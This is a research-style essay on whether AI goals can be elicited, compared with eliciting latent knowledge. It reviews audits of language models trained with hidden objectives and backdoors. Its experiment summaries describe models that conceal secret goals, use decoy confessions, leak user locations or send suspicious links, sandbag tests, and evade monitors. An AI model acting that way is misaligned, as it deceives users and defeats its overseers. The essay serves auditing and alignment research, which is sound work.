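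Christiano and colleagues found a way to get around the trusted operator, and a similar one works here. A reporter could imitate a better-informed observer who knows what kinds of goals researchers like to implant. It would pick up faint signs of fine-tuning and choose the likeliest goal from a familiar list. There is a hint of this in Shenoy and colleagues' results. Their add-on tended to report the behaviours it had trained on even when applied to models that had none of them. Overfitting could also explain this. Either way, the reporter might describe an unfamiliar goal as a familiar one.

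### Interpretations that make the labels true

Suppose the reporter were guaranteed to be a translator, which matches words to parts of the network and reports what those parts imply, without ever altering an answer to please people. Training would still have to choose which parts to match with which words, based on how well the results fitted the labels. If the network's representation of eggs happened to agree with every label about diamonds, "diamond" could end up meaning "egg". Training has no equivalent of the French speaker who eventually objects to a mistranslation of French.

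Being true under some interpretation is a weak requirement. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", meets it. A reporter could calculate what the human teacher would say and then construct a reading of the network that makes that answer true. It would technically be translating, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

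More labels make accidental matches rarer, and a rough count shows how quickly. Suppose a network has $N$ features that are each either on or off, that a reporter may combine any $k$ of them by any fixed rule, and that it has to match $n$ yes-or-no labels. If features unrelated to the question match each label with probability one half, the expected number of accidental matches is about

$$\binom{N}{k}\, 2^{2^k}\, 2^{-n}.$$

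The middle term is the number of possible rules, which is 256 when $k = 3$. With a million features, 40 labels would probably eliminate every individual feature that matched by chance, but about 39 million three-feature rules would still fit all 40 labels by chance. With 100 labels there would almost certainly be none, and with 6,000 the vault's owner could ignore chance matches.

Real features are not independent coin flips, and a preference for simple rules would eliminate many that fit only by coincidence. A label that picks one goal out of many also rules out more than a "yes" or "no" does, although the reporter then has more words to interpret. The exact numbers therefore don't mean much, but the count does suggest that a few dozen models may be too few for a flexible reporter and that a few hundred could be enough to rule out coincidences.

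Adding more labels of the same kind can't rule out a wrong interpretation that systematically matches them. In a set of models with implanted goals, "what the model is trying to do" always coincides with "what fine-tuning changed". A reporter could learn to report the change, match every label, and still fail to report a goal that the model had before fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on did report behaviours that were already in the model before its own training began, but in only 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when the behaviours came later.

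Goals are easier to misread than facts about the vault, because a mistake about what a system believes can hide a mistake about what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that people can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses at what an animal wants, so an observer can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With language models, both the desires and the beliefs are in doubt. A reporter that misread the beliefs of the tampering vault system could therefore name the wrong goal and still explain what the system did.

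Consistency between answers is a weaker constraint on goals for a similar reason. ARC's review of the prize proposals notes that a dishonest reporter can exploit facts that have little connection to anything else it is asked about, such as events on the far side of the Moon. The goal of a well-behaved system is nearly as isolated. The reporter could change its answer about the goal from "keep the diamond safe" to "keep the diamond on camera" without changing any of its answers about what is in the vault.

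### What makes goals easier to check

Labels for goals are scarce, but people may need fewer of them than labels for the diamond. One correct answer about a stable goal covers all 10,000 scenarios, while each of the 4,000 hard scenarios, where the camera missed something, needs its own answer about the diamond. If only 16 goals were plausible, four tests that each eliminated half of the remaining candidates would find the right one.

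Goals may also be easier to put into words. An attack on the vault could depend on some fact about transistors that no human understands, while the goal behind it might be to keep a picture on a screen. AuditBench's hidden behaviours include flattering deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, each of which fits in a short phrase. That is weak evidence, since the researchers could only choose behaviours they could describe. A goal that emerged in training might be much messier, and nobody has a list of basic drives for language models like the one for animals.

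Behaviour can also refute a wrong answer about a goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to give its owner a false belief. The owner can look sceptical and see whether the dog changes its tactics. Researchers can test a language model far more thoroughly, because they can change one detail of a prompt and run it again as often as they like. A claim about the model's goal has consequences for its behaviour in all of those runs, so researchers have many chances to refute a false one. People can't test the claim that the diamond is still there in this way when all they see is a flawless fake image, because the fake was designed to look the same whether or not the diamond is there.

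This advantage is smallest for a system that hides its goal. Suppose 5 of the 16 plausible goals would lead the system to behave well whenever people might be watching. Staged tests could rule out the other 11, but they could not tell those 5 apart unless the system mistook a test for a real opportunity.

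## Which of the two problems is harder

If eliciting goals reduces to ELK, it can't be much harder than ELK. Most of the evidence that ELK is hard consists of counterexamples to particular methods, but Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers every training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour. How much the theorem matters for eliciting goals depends on its definitions of belief and honesty.

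### The impossibility theorem

The setting is a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables describe the agent's choices, and a utility variable represents its score in training. In one example, the agent reads pieces of code and judges whether each is correct. The chance variable $Y$ is whether the code is correct, the decision variable $D$ is the agent's answer, and $E$ is the verdict of a human engineer who also inspects the code. The score is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise, so it depends on $Y$ only through the engineer's verdict.

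The agent has a diagram of its own, with the same variables but perhaps the wrong arrows or probabilities. Its beliefs are the probabilities that this diagram implies, given what it observes. If the agent observes $o$, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y},$$

where the subscript $A$ marks the agent's own probabilities. An honest agent therefore gives its best guess, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who is convinced that his linesmen have taken bribes. The linesmen are in fact always right, but he overrules them and calls a player offside who was not. His call is honest and false.

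The theorem shows why rewarding true answers can fail to make an agent honest, even if developers never make a mistake in training. Developers might hope that rewarding true answers would work because, when an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

1. Compare two scoring rules. One pays the agent for the most probable answer given what it observes, and the other pays it for matching the engineer.
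2. While the engineer is always right, the same answers are best under both rules, so the training scores can't distinguish them.
3. Now the agent meets code that someone wrote to fool reviewers. The engineer passes a faulty piece, and the two rules reward opposite answers.
4. An agent that is perfect at matching the engineer gets full marks in training and gives dishonest answers about the deceptive code. A training procedure that might return any agent with full marks might return this one.

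Suppose the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training. If the agent is 90% sure that some code is faulty but 80% sure that the engineer will pass it, its expected score is 0.8 for answering "correct" and 0.2 for answering "faulty". Every agent that maximises its score will therefore give the dishonest answer.

The paper's theorem is weaker than its title suggests. The fourth step assumes that the developers cannot rule out either agent as the result of training. A regularizer that demonstrably favoured the honest agent would remove that assumption, and Christiano and colleagues looked for one in penalties on complexity and computation time. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, so that training could reward an agent for its beliefs as well as its answers. The theorem also does not exclude a method that produces an honest agent 99%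 of the time, since the proof shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

The proof by Friedl and colleagues adds to the SmartVault story by showing that the ambiguity between an honest agent and one that imitates its evaluator remains even with a shared vocabulary, in which every question refers unambiguously to one variable. In the SmartVault story, people and the predictor use different concepts, so the story alone doesn't rule out translation between them as the only source of the problem.

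### Whether these beliefs include the agent's goal

In this framework, a question asks for the value of a named variable. The diagram includes the utility variable, so formally someone could ask about it, but a correct answer would only give the score on one occasion. The agent's goal is the rule by which it ranks its options. Matching the engineer and giving the most probable answer are two such rules, and neither is the value of a variable. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out more general questions, such as those about the causal structure of the world.

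Their proof also relies on this separation. The agent with the wrong goal has a world model that is correct "up to the utility function". This agent can agree with the honest agent about the code and about what the engineer will say, just as the two vault systems agreed about what tampering would do. An agent could therefore be honest by this definition without having to report its goal.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines beliefs differently, as any statements of probability that follow from an agent's internal model, which includes a utility variable. For example, an agent might believe that a certain decision has an 80% chance of leading to a certain level of utility. The paper also assumes that the agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its model. Someone who could elicit all these beliefs could work out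 how the agent would rank its options in any situation, so for agents of this kind eliciting goals does reduce to eliciting beliefs. The reduction depends on that assumption because it links the utility variable to the agent's choices. Without it, the agent's beliefs about the variable might just be accurate beliefs about how somebody else scores the agent.

One could also try to repair the framework of Friedl and colleagues by adding a chance variable $G$ for the agent's goal, with values such as "keep the diamond safe" and "keep the diamond on camera". The honest answer to "What is your goal?" would then be the value of $G$ that the agent finds most probable. That answer could still be as wrong as the referee's. Capable agents form accurate beliefs about the code because their best answer depends on facts about the code. But their best answer to a question that developers can grade doesn't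 depend on $G$, so an agent could score perfectly while believing something false about its own goal.

### What the theorem implies for goals

Suppose that eliciting goals reduces to ELK, and that the theorem rules out solving ELK by a certain kind of training. Then nobody can find a system's goals by first solving ELK in that way. There may still be another way to find them, just as it is easy to test whether a large number is prime even though factoring large numbers is hard. The impossibility would carry over only if ELK reduced to eliciting goals.

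However, the proof can be applied to goals directly, without any reduction. Let the agent in the diagram be a reporter that examines other models, like the add-on that Shenoy and colleagues trained on hundreds of fine-tuned models. The examined model's goal is then an ordinary chance variable in the reporter's environment. Researchers grade the reporter's answers, and their grades are correct for every model in the training set because they chose those models' goals. Outside the training set, there is a model whose goal the researchers would get wrong, perhaps because the model hides it. The proof's four steps then apply as before. A procedure that might return any reporter with a perfect training score might return one that names the goal the researchers would name, rather than the model's actual goal.

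The theorem therefore also applies to the most obvious way of eliciting goals, training a reporter on graded answers. The same exceptions apply, so a suitable regularizer or feedback from inside the network could overcome the obstacle here too. The obstacle doesn't make either problem harder than the other, but the supply of labels differs between them, which makes the obstacle more pressing for goals.

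### Starting from a known goal

Friedl and colleagues derive their theorem from a more general lemma about goals. If training scores can't distinguish the intended objective from another, training may produce an agent that pursues the other objective in new circumstances. The agent that imitates the engineer is a special case, since its goal is to match the engineer's verdicts. If dishonesty comes from having the wrong goal, then overseers who can find out an agent's goal can also tell whether to believe its answers, so ELK might reduce to eliciting goals.

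A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, supports part of this idea. It concerns an agent whose utility function is known. Testers change parts of the agent's environment, tell it what they changed, and watch what it does. If the agent responds nearly optimally to every such change, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility.

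The method works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent treats patients with one of two drugs and scores only cures. Drug A can cure only patients with a certain hidden trait, while drug B, as everyone including the agent knows, cures 60% of all patients. Testers vary the share $\alpha$ of patients who have the trait and find that the agent switches from B to A when $\alpha$ passes 0.75. At that point it must consider the drugs equally good. If $p$ is the cure rate it expects from drug A among patients with the trait, then

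$$0.75\,p = 0.60, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.80.$$

The testers have learned what the agent believes about drug A without asking it. A companion theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that can pursue many different multi-step goals. When goals chain together $n$ subgoals, the bound on the error in each probability that testers extract shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a chain four times as long halves the bound.

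Suppose the testers don't know how the agent scores outcomes. It might believe that drug A cures every patient with the trait but value each of those cures only 0.8 times as much as a cure by drug B, perhaps because of side effects. It would switch at the same point, because $0.75 \times 1 \times 0.8$ is also 0.60, and no other choice of $\alpha$ would reveal the difference. As Levine notes, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from its behaviour without further assumptions, even in principle. Solving either problem would make the other easier.

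Even knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict its behavior in a new environment if testers have seen it in only one. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work in its training environment, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. It then has to treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One internal model implies success rates of 20% and 80% for the two treatments in these patients, and another implies 80% and 40%. Both models fit everything observed in training, so testers who know that the AI's goal is for its patients to recover still can't predict which treatment it will prefer.

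These methods also require many experiments, whereas a person who could establish that a system aims to answer truthfully could just ask it questions. That would be a more useful reduction of ELK to eliciting goals, but it requires several things that a method for eliciting goals would not provide.

First, someone has to produce a system with that aim. A perfect method for eliciting goals might only show that every system so far aims at something else. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing ELK with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them, so the auction produces honest bids without changing the bidders' goals. This works because the winner actually receives the object. ELK requires honest answers even when the agent gains nothing from giving them, so the training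 has to shape what the agent aims at.

Developers could train systems repeatedly until one passed the check. If one run in a hundred produced the right aim, they would need a hundred runs on average, far more computation than ARC's standard allows. The check would also have to be extremely reliable. At that success rate, if it passed even 1% of the systems with other aims, about half of the systems that passed would have the wrong aim.

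The truthful system also needs access to the relevant knowledge. An honest reporter can only describe the vault as it understands it, and the predictor may understand it better. Even within a single model, some information may guide behaviour without being available to the model when it answers questions, as Gurnee and colleagues found when Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at the right column.

The remaining requirement is translation into human concepts. A capable system that aims to tell people the truth has a reason to work out what they mean by "diamond", and could ask them when it is unsure. Levine also describes Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other. But overseers need some translation before they can verify that aim at all. They have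 to establish that the system pursues truth as people understand it, rather than, for instance, agreement with whatever the cameras will later show. A method that could do this for every question people might ask would already have solved much of the translation problem in ELK.

In the LessWrong post *elk shaving*, a critic of the ELK report asks how trusting an elicited answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people in general. In the report's SmartVault example, people can trust the reporter's answers about a plan without trusting the separate search that chose it. The question is much harder to answer if the component that holds the knowledge also makes plans.

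### When the predictor contains a planner

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider predictors that themselves learn or plan. They aren't very worried about ordinary reasoning inside the predictor, because a reporter could translate the conclusions of a chain of logical deductions as it would any other part of the predictor's model. They worry more about cases where the predictor creates or uses another model with knowledge of its own.

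For example, once the predictor has worked out which objects are in the vault, it might train a small model to simulate how they interact. The small model may represent what it learns in terms that neither people nor the main reporter understand. The predictor may also train a new one for each scene, so no fixed translation would work for all of them. The reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem each time by training an inner reporter to answer questions about the small model.

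It might not do this honestly. The report describes a "meta-human-simulator", which uses ordinary gradient descent to train its inner reporter to give the answers a person would give. On questions that people can check, this reporter does as well as an honest one. ARC's researchers were writing a long report about why people should avoid this shortcut, but nothing in the training loss gives the predictor those reasons.

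In a related case, the predictor contains both a world model and a planner, which uses the world model to choose steps that lead to a low loss. The steps might be calculations on an internal scratchpad. The knowledge people want to elicit is in the world model, but the planner determines how it is used, including how questions are answered.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three approaches to both cases. One is imitative generalization, which here means learning the inner world model directly, in a form that people can use with AI help. The inner model may be simpler than the whole predictor, which must also contain a planner. People would then do the planning themselves, and ELK would apply to the inner model as it does in the original SmartVault. When the predictor trains small models of its own, training would instead help people locate the inner learning process and apply ELK to it.

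Another approach is to require the predictor to give a certificate, or evidence that its answer is good, with each answer. Suppose, for instance, that the fastest function that answers a wide range of easy questions correctly can be trusted on hard ones. The predictor would have to show that its answer came from such a function. The best way to get this evidence might be to apply ELK to its own inner model. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible for a predictor that trains small models, but see huge uncertainties.

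The last approach is to do nothing special and hope that a method that makes the outer reporter honest also makes the inner reporter honest. For example, if the method rewards a reporter for relying on the earliest possible stages of the predictor's computation, the inner reporter might come to rely on the earliest stages of the inner model. Christiano and colleagues don't find this especially likely for any method they consider. They are also sceptical that it would work for a planner, which might treat questions differently once it recognised that they could not have come from training.

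They set these cases aside because a solution would probably build on one for the simpler problem of translating between a predictor's concepts and people's. They think the harder cases could plausibly be straightforward after that, but could also plausibly contain most of the difficulty. In a footnote, they suggest that their existing techniques may already be close to solving the translation problem, and that most of the remaining complications may come from learned optimization.

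This part of ELK matters most for goals, because an unintended goal that guides planning would be in the planner, as its criterion for choosing between plans. The standard SmartVault has no such hidden criterion, so someone could solve the best-understood version of ELK without dealing with a system that has a hidden goal.

The three approaches are also meant to extract the contents of the inner world model, which don't include the planner's criterion. Imitative generalization replaces the planner with people, which may remove an unintended goal but doesn't identify it. A certificate supports an answer about the vault, and the planner could supply a sound one whatever its goal. Doing nothing relies on the planner continuing to pursue low loss on questions that can't affect its loss. The report's example assumes that the planner's goal is low loss, but a planner that emerged in training might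 have a different goal that had led to the same behaviour.

In one case discussed in the appendix, ELK itself depends on an AI's goals. A very capable predictor might design a new kind of AI and run it on the scratchpad, and methods developed for neural networks might not work on it. Christiano and colleagues leave this problem to future people and AI systems, but they would want to know whether the predictor is adequately motivated to make its own creations safe. They believe a system built by imitative generalization would have this motivation, but they are unsure about the other two approaches.

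If a predictor contains a planner, people would need to know something about the predictor's goals before they could rely on it to extract the knowledge in whatever it builds. A complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would then be harder than eliciting goals, because it would have to include much of the work of getting the goals right. The simpler version of ELK, for a predictor without a planner, is not clearly harder than eliciting goals, since solving it could leave the goals of planning systems unknown.

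## Experiments with models whose hidden goals are known

Researchers can test whether honesty on checkable questions extends to questions about goals (premise 4) by giving a model a goal to hide, then seeing whether honesty training on other questions leads it to reveal the goal. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) ran an unusually direct test of this kind in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained a model to be honest about its answers to school questions, then checked whether it would admit to a secret objective.

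### From school questions to secret objectives

Li and colleagues took 385 high-school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned each question into two short conversations. In one, the assistant gives the right answer, the user asks whether that was true, and the assistant says yes. In the other, the assistant gives the wrong answer and, when asked, says that it was not telling the truth. In one example, the wrong answer is that the death of cells through injury or disease is called apoptosis (the correct term is necrosis).

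The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them. On new questions, it gave a false answer 39% of the time and judged its own answers correctly 96% of the time.

The test tasks were much longer, at 20 to 150 turns, and each combined an ordinary job with a hidden objective. In one, the model booked flights for visitors to a conference while favouring American Airlines, whose flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it tutored a user while trying either to get the user's email address or to send the user a suspicious link. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, contained the hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. A control version of each task had only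 the ordinary job.

After each run, the team asked the model whether it was trying to complete a secret objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of real hidden objectives that the model admits to, and precision is the share of its admissions that are true:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

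Each task gave 200 answers from runs with a hidden objective and 200 from runs without one. If the model admits to a hidden objective in 194 of the 200 answers where it has one, and claims one in 2 of the 200 where it doesn't, recall is 0.97, precision is 194/196 or about 0.99, and F1 is 0.98. A model that always denies having a hidden objective gets an F1 of 0, even though half of its denials are true.

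GPT-4.1's average score over the four tasks was 0 before the fine-tuning and 0.98 after it. The team also asked two questions each about transparency, harm and compliance with rules. The last column of the table covers a variant in which the fine-tuned model answered questions about runs by the original GPT-4.1.

| Topic of the two questions | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after fine-tuning | F1 on the original model's runs |
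|---|---|---|---|
| Secret objective | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.93 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03, 0.13 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.13, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.70 |
| Harm | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.55 | 0.22, 0.51 |

The model admitted to having a secret objective much more readily than to doing harm. Booking expensive flights isn't obviously harmful, which explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training made the model less likely to apply words like "harmful" to itself. This is a problem for any plan to ask an AI "are you planning to kill us?", because that question is also about harm.

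The team followed the multiple-choice question with three open ones to find out what the objective was. The first asked the model to complete the sentence "My secret objective is". They had split each objective into three details. For the flights, these were that the model favoured one airline, that the airline was American, and that it cost more. A detail counted as revealed if the model mentioned it in at least half of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. The order of the questions mattered, because the model denied or refused more often when the interrogation opened with "What is your secret objective?"

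A model can also confess to a false objective to hide its real one. In the decoy condition, the team added a plausible, innocent objective to the prompt, which the model could cite if it let slip that it had a second objective. The model still revealed the same share of true details in three of the four tasks, and it mentioned the decoy in only 10–32% of interrogations. When the team wrote the start of a confession for an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 without a decoy, Claude revealed every detail. With a decoy available, the share fell by 40–48% in three of the four tasks, and Claude cited the decoy nearly every time.

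### Honesty or disobedience

The system prompt had told the model to keep its objectives secret, so a model that had merely become worse at obeying system prompts would also have revealed them. Fine-tuning did make GPT-4.1 less obedient. On 247 tests in which a user asked for something the system prompt ruled out, none of them about lying, it obeyed the system prompt 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 61% after. Learning to give wrong answers caused the drop. When the team trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as context, it stayed obedient but revealed nothing about its objectives in any task.

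Disobedience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing only the admissions had large effects. Li and colleagues built another training set from very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently gets wrong. They made two versions with the same first answers. In one, the model learned to call its usual, mistaken answer true, and in the other it learned to call that answer false and the correct one true. Honesty about objectives mostly disappeared when the admissions followed the facts and largely returned when they followed what the model believed. Reversing a random tenth of the admissions in the original training set also weakened the effect.

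This may be the paper's most useful result for ELK. The model seems to have learned to report what it believed, and training it on labels that contradicted its beliefs taught it something else, even when the labels were correct. ARC's easy questions avoid this problem because people and the predictor agree about the answers. Questions about goals may not avoid it, since trainers who reward the answer "I want to help" may be rewarding something the model doesn't believe, which could weaken the honesty they had built up on other questions.

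The model's honesty was also less general than a single habit would be. When the training examples included an instruction to admit factual errors, the model revealed no details in two tasks, perhaps because the instruction already explained the admissions in the examples. An instruction to value honesty above everything else improved the results in two of the four tasks.

The authors' main qualification is that their method elicits what someone instructed the model to do, whether or not the model did it. The models completed their hidden objectives in 45–100% of runs, depending on the task, but the fine-tuned model admitted to having one almost every time. The last column of the table makes the same point more strongly. There the fine-tuned model reported objectives that another model had pursued, and it could do so because the instructions were in the text in front of it. (It was also easier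 to mislead with decoys.)

The experiment supports premise 4 in a case where premise 2, that the system knows its goal, is true by design. The model was always given its objective in its instructions, and the training made it willing to repeat that objective. Li and colleagues warn that objectives that come from training might behave differently, and that a model might pursue one without being able to state it. Although the fine-tuning made the model more honest about its hidden objectives, the model still completed them about as often as before and evaded an automated monitor about as well.

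### Goals trained into the weights

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had already set a harder test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

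Other researchers later built an openly available copy of this model, with 52 behaviours that all serve the same objective. Shenoy and colleagues attached their add-on for self-reports to it and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on. The model had developed one of the 16 without direct training, by extending the pattern to a new case, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

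But the model's self-reports described behaviours that resulted from its goal, not the goal itself, which was to get high scores from reward models. One possible reason is that the add-on was trained on models with a single behaviour each, so it never learned to find what many behaviours have in common. Another is that the model contained no description of the common aim to report. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

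Split Personality Training avoids the need to name the goal. It trains into the model a second, "honest" persona that reviews the model's answers and ends its review with a pass or a fail. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites a 96% detection rate for this method on the same auditing game. An overseer who gets a "fail" knows that something is wrong but still has to find out what goal the model is pursuing.

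A single model supports only weak conclusions, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a hidden behaviour. They trained some on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 documents about imaginary evaluations in which an AI called PRISM-4 shows the behaviour, and then gave them a prompt saying that they were PRISM-4.

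The team also trained every model not to confess. One method had the model imitate answers with the revealing parts removed. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also penalized the original confessions.

An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then talked to each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool the team tested. That tool drops the chat format and has the model under investigation continue many text openings written by a helper model.

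Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for the same investigator with their add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The lead is only about one percentage point over the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their own tool.

One tool was meant to make the models honest by adding a vector, computed from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, to their internal activity. The success rate fell to 22.3% with this tool. The models confessed more, but often to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

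### Reading the goal or reading the training data

How the researchers had instilled a behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the investigator used. The text-continuation tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

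The training data probably explains much of the first of these figures. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 tends to produce similar documents when it continues a text, and the investigator can read the answer in them. There may be no such documents to recover for a goal that arose by accident.

Sometimes the investigator used a trace of the training data to find the behaviour and then confirmed it separately. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. When Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write the user's side of conversations, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, a leftover from training. The investigator then posed as staff of different AI laboratories and confirmed that the model treated them differently. Using these generated user turns, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14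 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested a case where the training text couldn't have given the answer away. They built nine models that comply with harmful requests if both the request and the reply are in a cipher. The training data was either harmless or encrypted, so a person who read it might have noticed nothing. The team summarized each model's self-reports into five guesses, and one of the guesses was right in 57.8% of attempts. The reports described the model's willingness to comply but never mentioned the cipher. The models seem to have reported a disposition, though it was a disposition to obey and hardly a goal of their own.

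Kutsyk and Zieliński use the training data deliberately. Their method compares a model's internal activity on up to 500 of its training examples with its activity on ordinary prompts. It then trains an add-on that keeps this difference active while the model answers general questions about itself. The add-on is meant to keep the behaviour "in mind", because the model would otherwise say that it is helpful and harmless.

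They tested this on seven hidden behaviours in the model Qwen3-14B, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but not to other recipes. The method detected all seven. On the same models, the success rates of Shenoy and colleagues' add-on ranged from 0% to 100%. Where it never found the hidden behaviour, more than 95% of its answers described an incorrect one. The new method produced about half as many of these false descriptions.

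A method that starts from the training data might only describe that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński report, however, that the method also predicted broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the examples, and that the self-reports followed the model's acquisition of the behaviour. If that holds up, the reports reflect what the model learned and not only the content of the examples. But the method still requires a particular set of examples that produced the behaviour, which an auditor who suspects that a goal emerged somewhere in months of general training does not have.

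### Models that read another model's activity

Activation oracles come close to ARC's design for a reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several language models to take in another copy's internal activity and answer questions about it. They used about a million questions about a model's prompt, simple properties of a text, or the words just before or after the passage that produced the activity. People or computers can check the answers to all of these questions. None of the activity used in training came from models with hidden goals.

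The team then tried the oracle on 20 models that play a guessing game much like Make Me Say. The models had learned the secret word through fine-tuning, and it appeared nowhere in the prompt. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, models followed a hidden instruction given to them in coded form. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

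These scores are low for anyone relying on a single answer, but they are evidence that training on easy questions about internal activity carries over to some concealed facts. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the oracle also described something closer to a goal than the word itself when it said that the game's aim is to get the user to guess the word.

The oracle did less well at finding what was wrong with a model. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, and gave the oracle the difference in each model's activity before and after fine-tuning. An auditor that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5. A score of 2 means that the auditor identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was off about the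 model. The oracle had therefore detected a trace of the training data, though there may have been little more to find, since most of the six models behaved normally outside their subject.

An oracle can also cheat much like the human simulator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and answer from that text, as an outsider with a transcript could. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 imaginary people, such as their favourite food, and gave the oracle only the activity from a sentence containing the person's name. For the open models, the oracle got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training, so it must have read something that wasn't in the text. But the models that had learned the facts got over 80% right when asked directly. When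 a model has no reason to hide something, asking it may work far better than reading its activity.

The paper on the oracles reports that they often guess wrong and seldom express doubt, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on has a similar fault, which they measured on two models that deliberately do badly on some tests. Ten other methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the add-on, the models claimed to be holding back in 33.0% of answers, but comparable models that were not holding back made the same claim in 15.8% of theirs. A single such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is holding back.

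### Silence from a model that does not know

A model that doesn't disclose its goal may be hiding it or may be unable to describe it. The difference matters for the reduction because better honesty training might help if the model is hiding its goal, but would not help if the model can't describe it.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found a way to separate the two. They used 14 AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had received the weaker form of training against confession. For each one, they trained a fresh copy of the underlying Llama model, the student, to imitate the original's replies to everyday requests. Then they asked both models 50 questions, such as what made them different from other AI assistants.

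When pressed hard for an answer, the original models confessed in 22% of replies and the students in 65%. With a milder prompt that encouraged honesty, the rates were 7% and 40%. The students' rates come from the stage of training at which each student confessed most, which inflates them somewhat, but the team checked that the result did not depend on this choice. An auditor who saw three replies without being told the behaviour could identify at least its topic 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the original models.

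The students seem to have learned about the behaviours faster than they learned to conceal them. For some behaviours, confessions rose early in training and then fell, as one would expect if concealment was learned later. The students also didn't need to see a behaviour to learn about it. One teacher model becomes steadily more peppy over a conversation. Single replies can't show this, but its student still confessed more than 80% of the time. Removing every training example that displayed a behaviour also made no significant difference. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it works best when student and teacher started as the same model. A smaller Llama model trained on the same replies confessed only 18% of the time.

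Some of the confessions would have occurred even if the teacher had no hidden behaviour. The team repeated the procedure with an ordinary teacher, and for 12 of the 14 behaviours the student "confessed" in at most 1.5% of replies. For the other two the figure was 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, these students often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting their developer, which happened to match the behaviour being tested.

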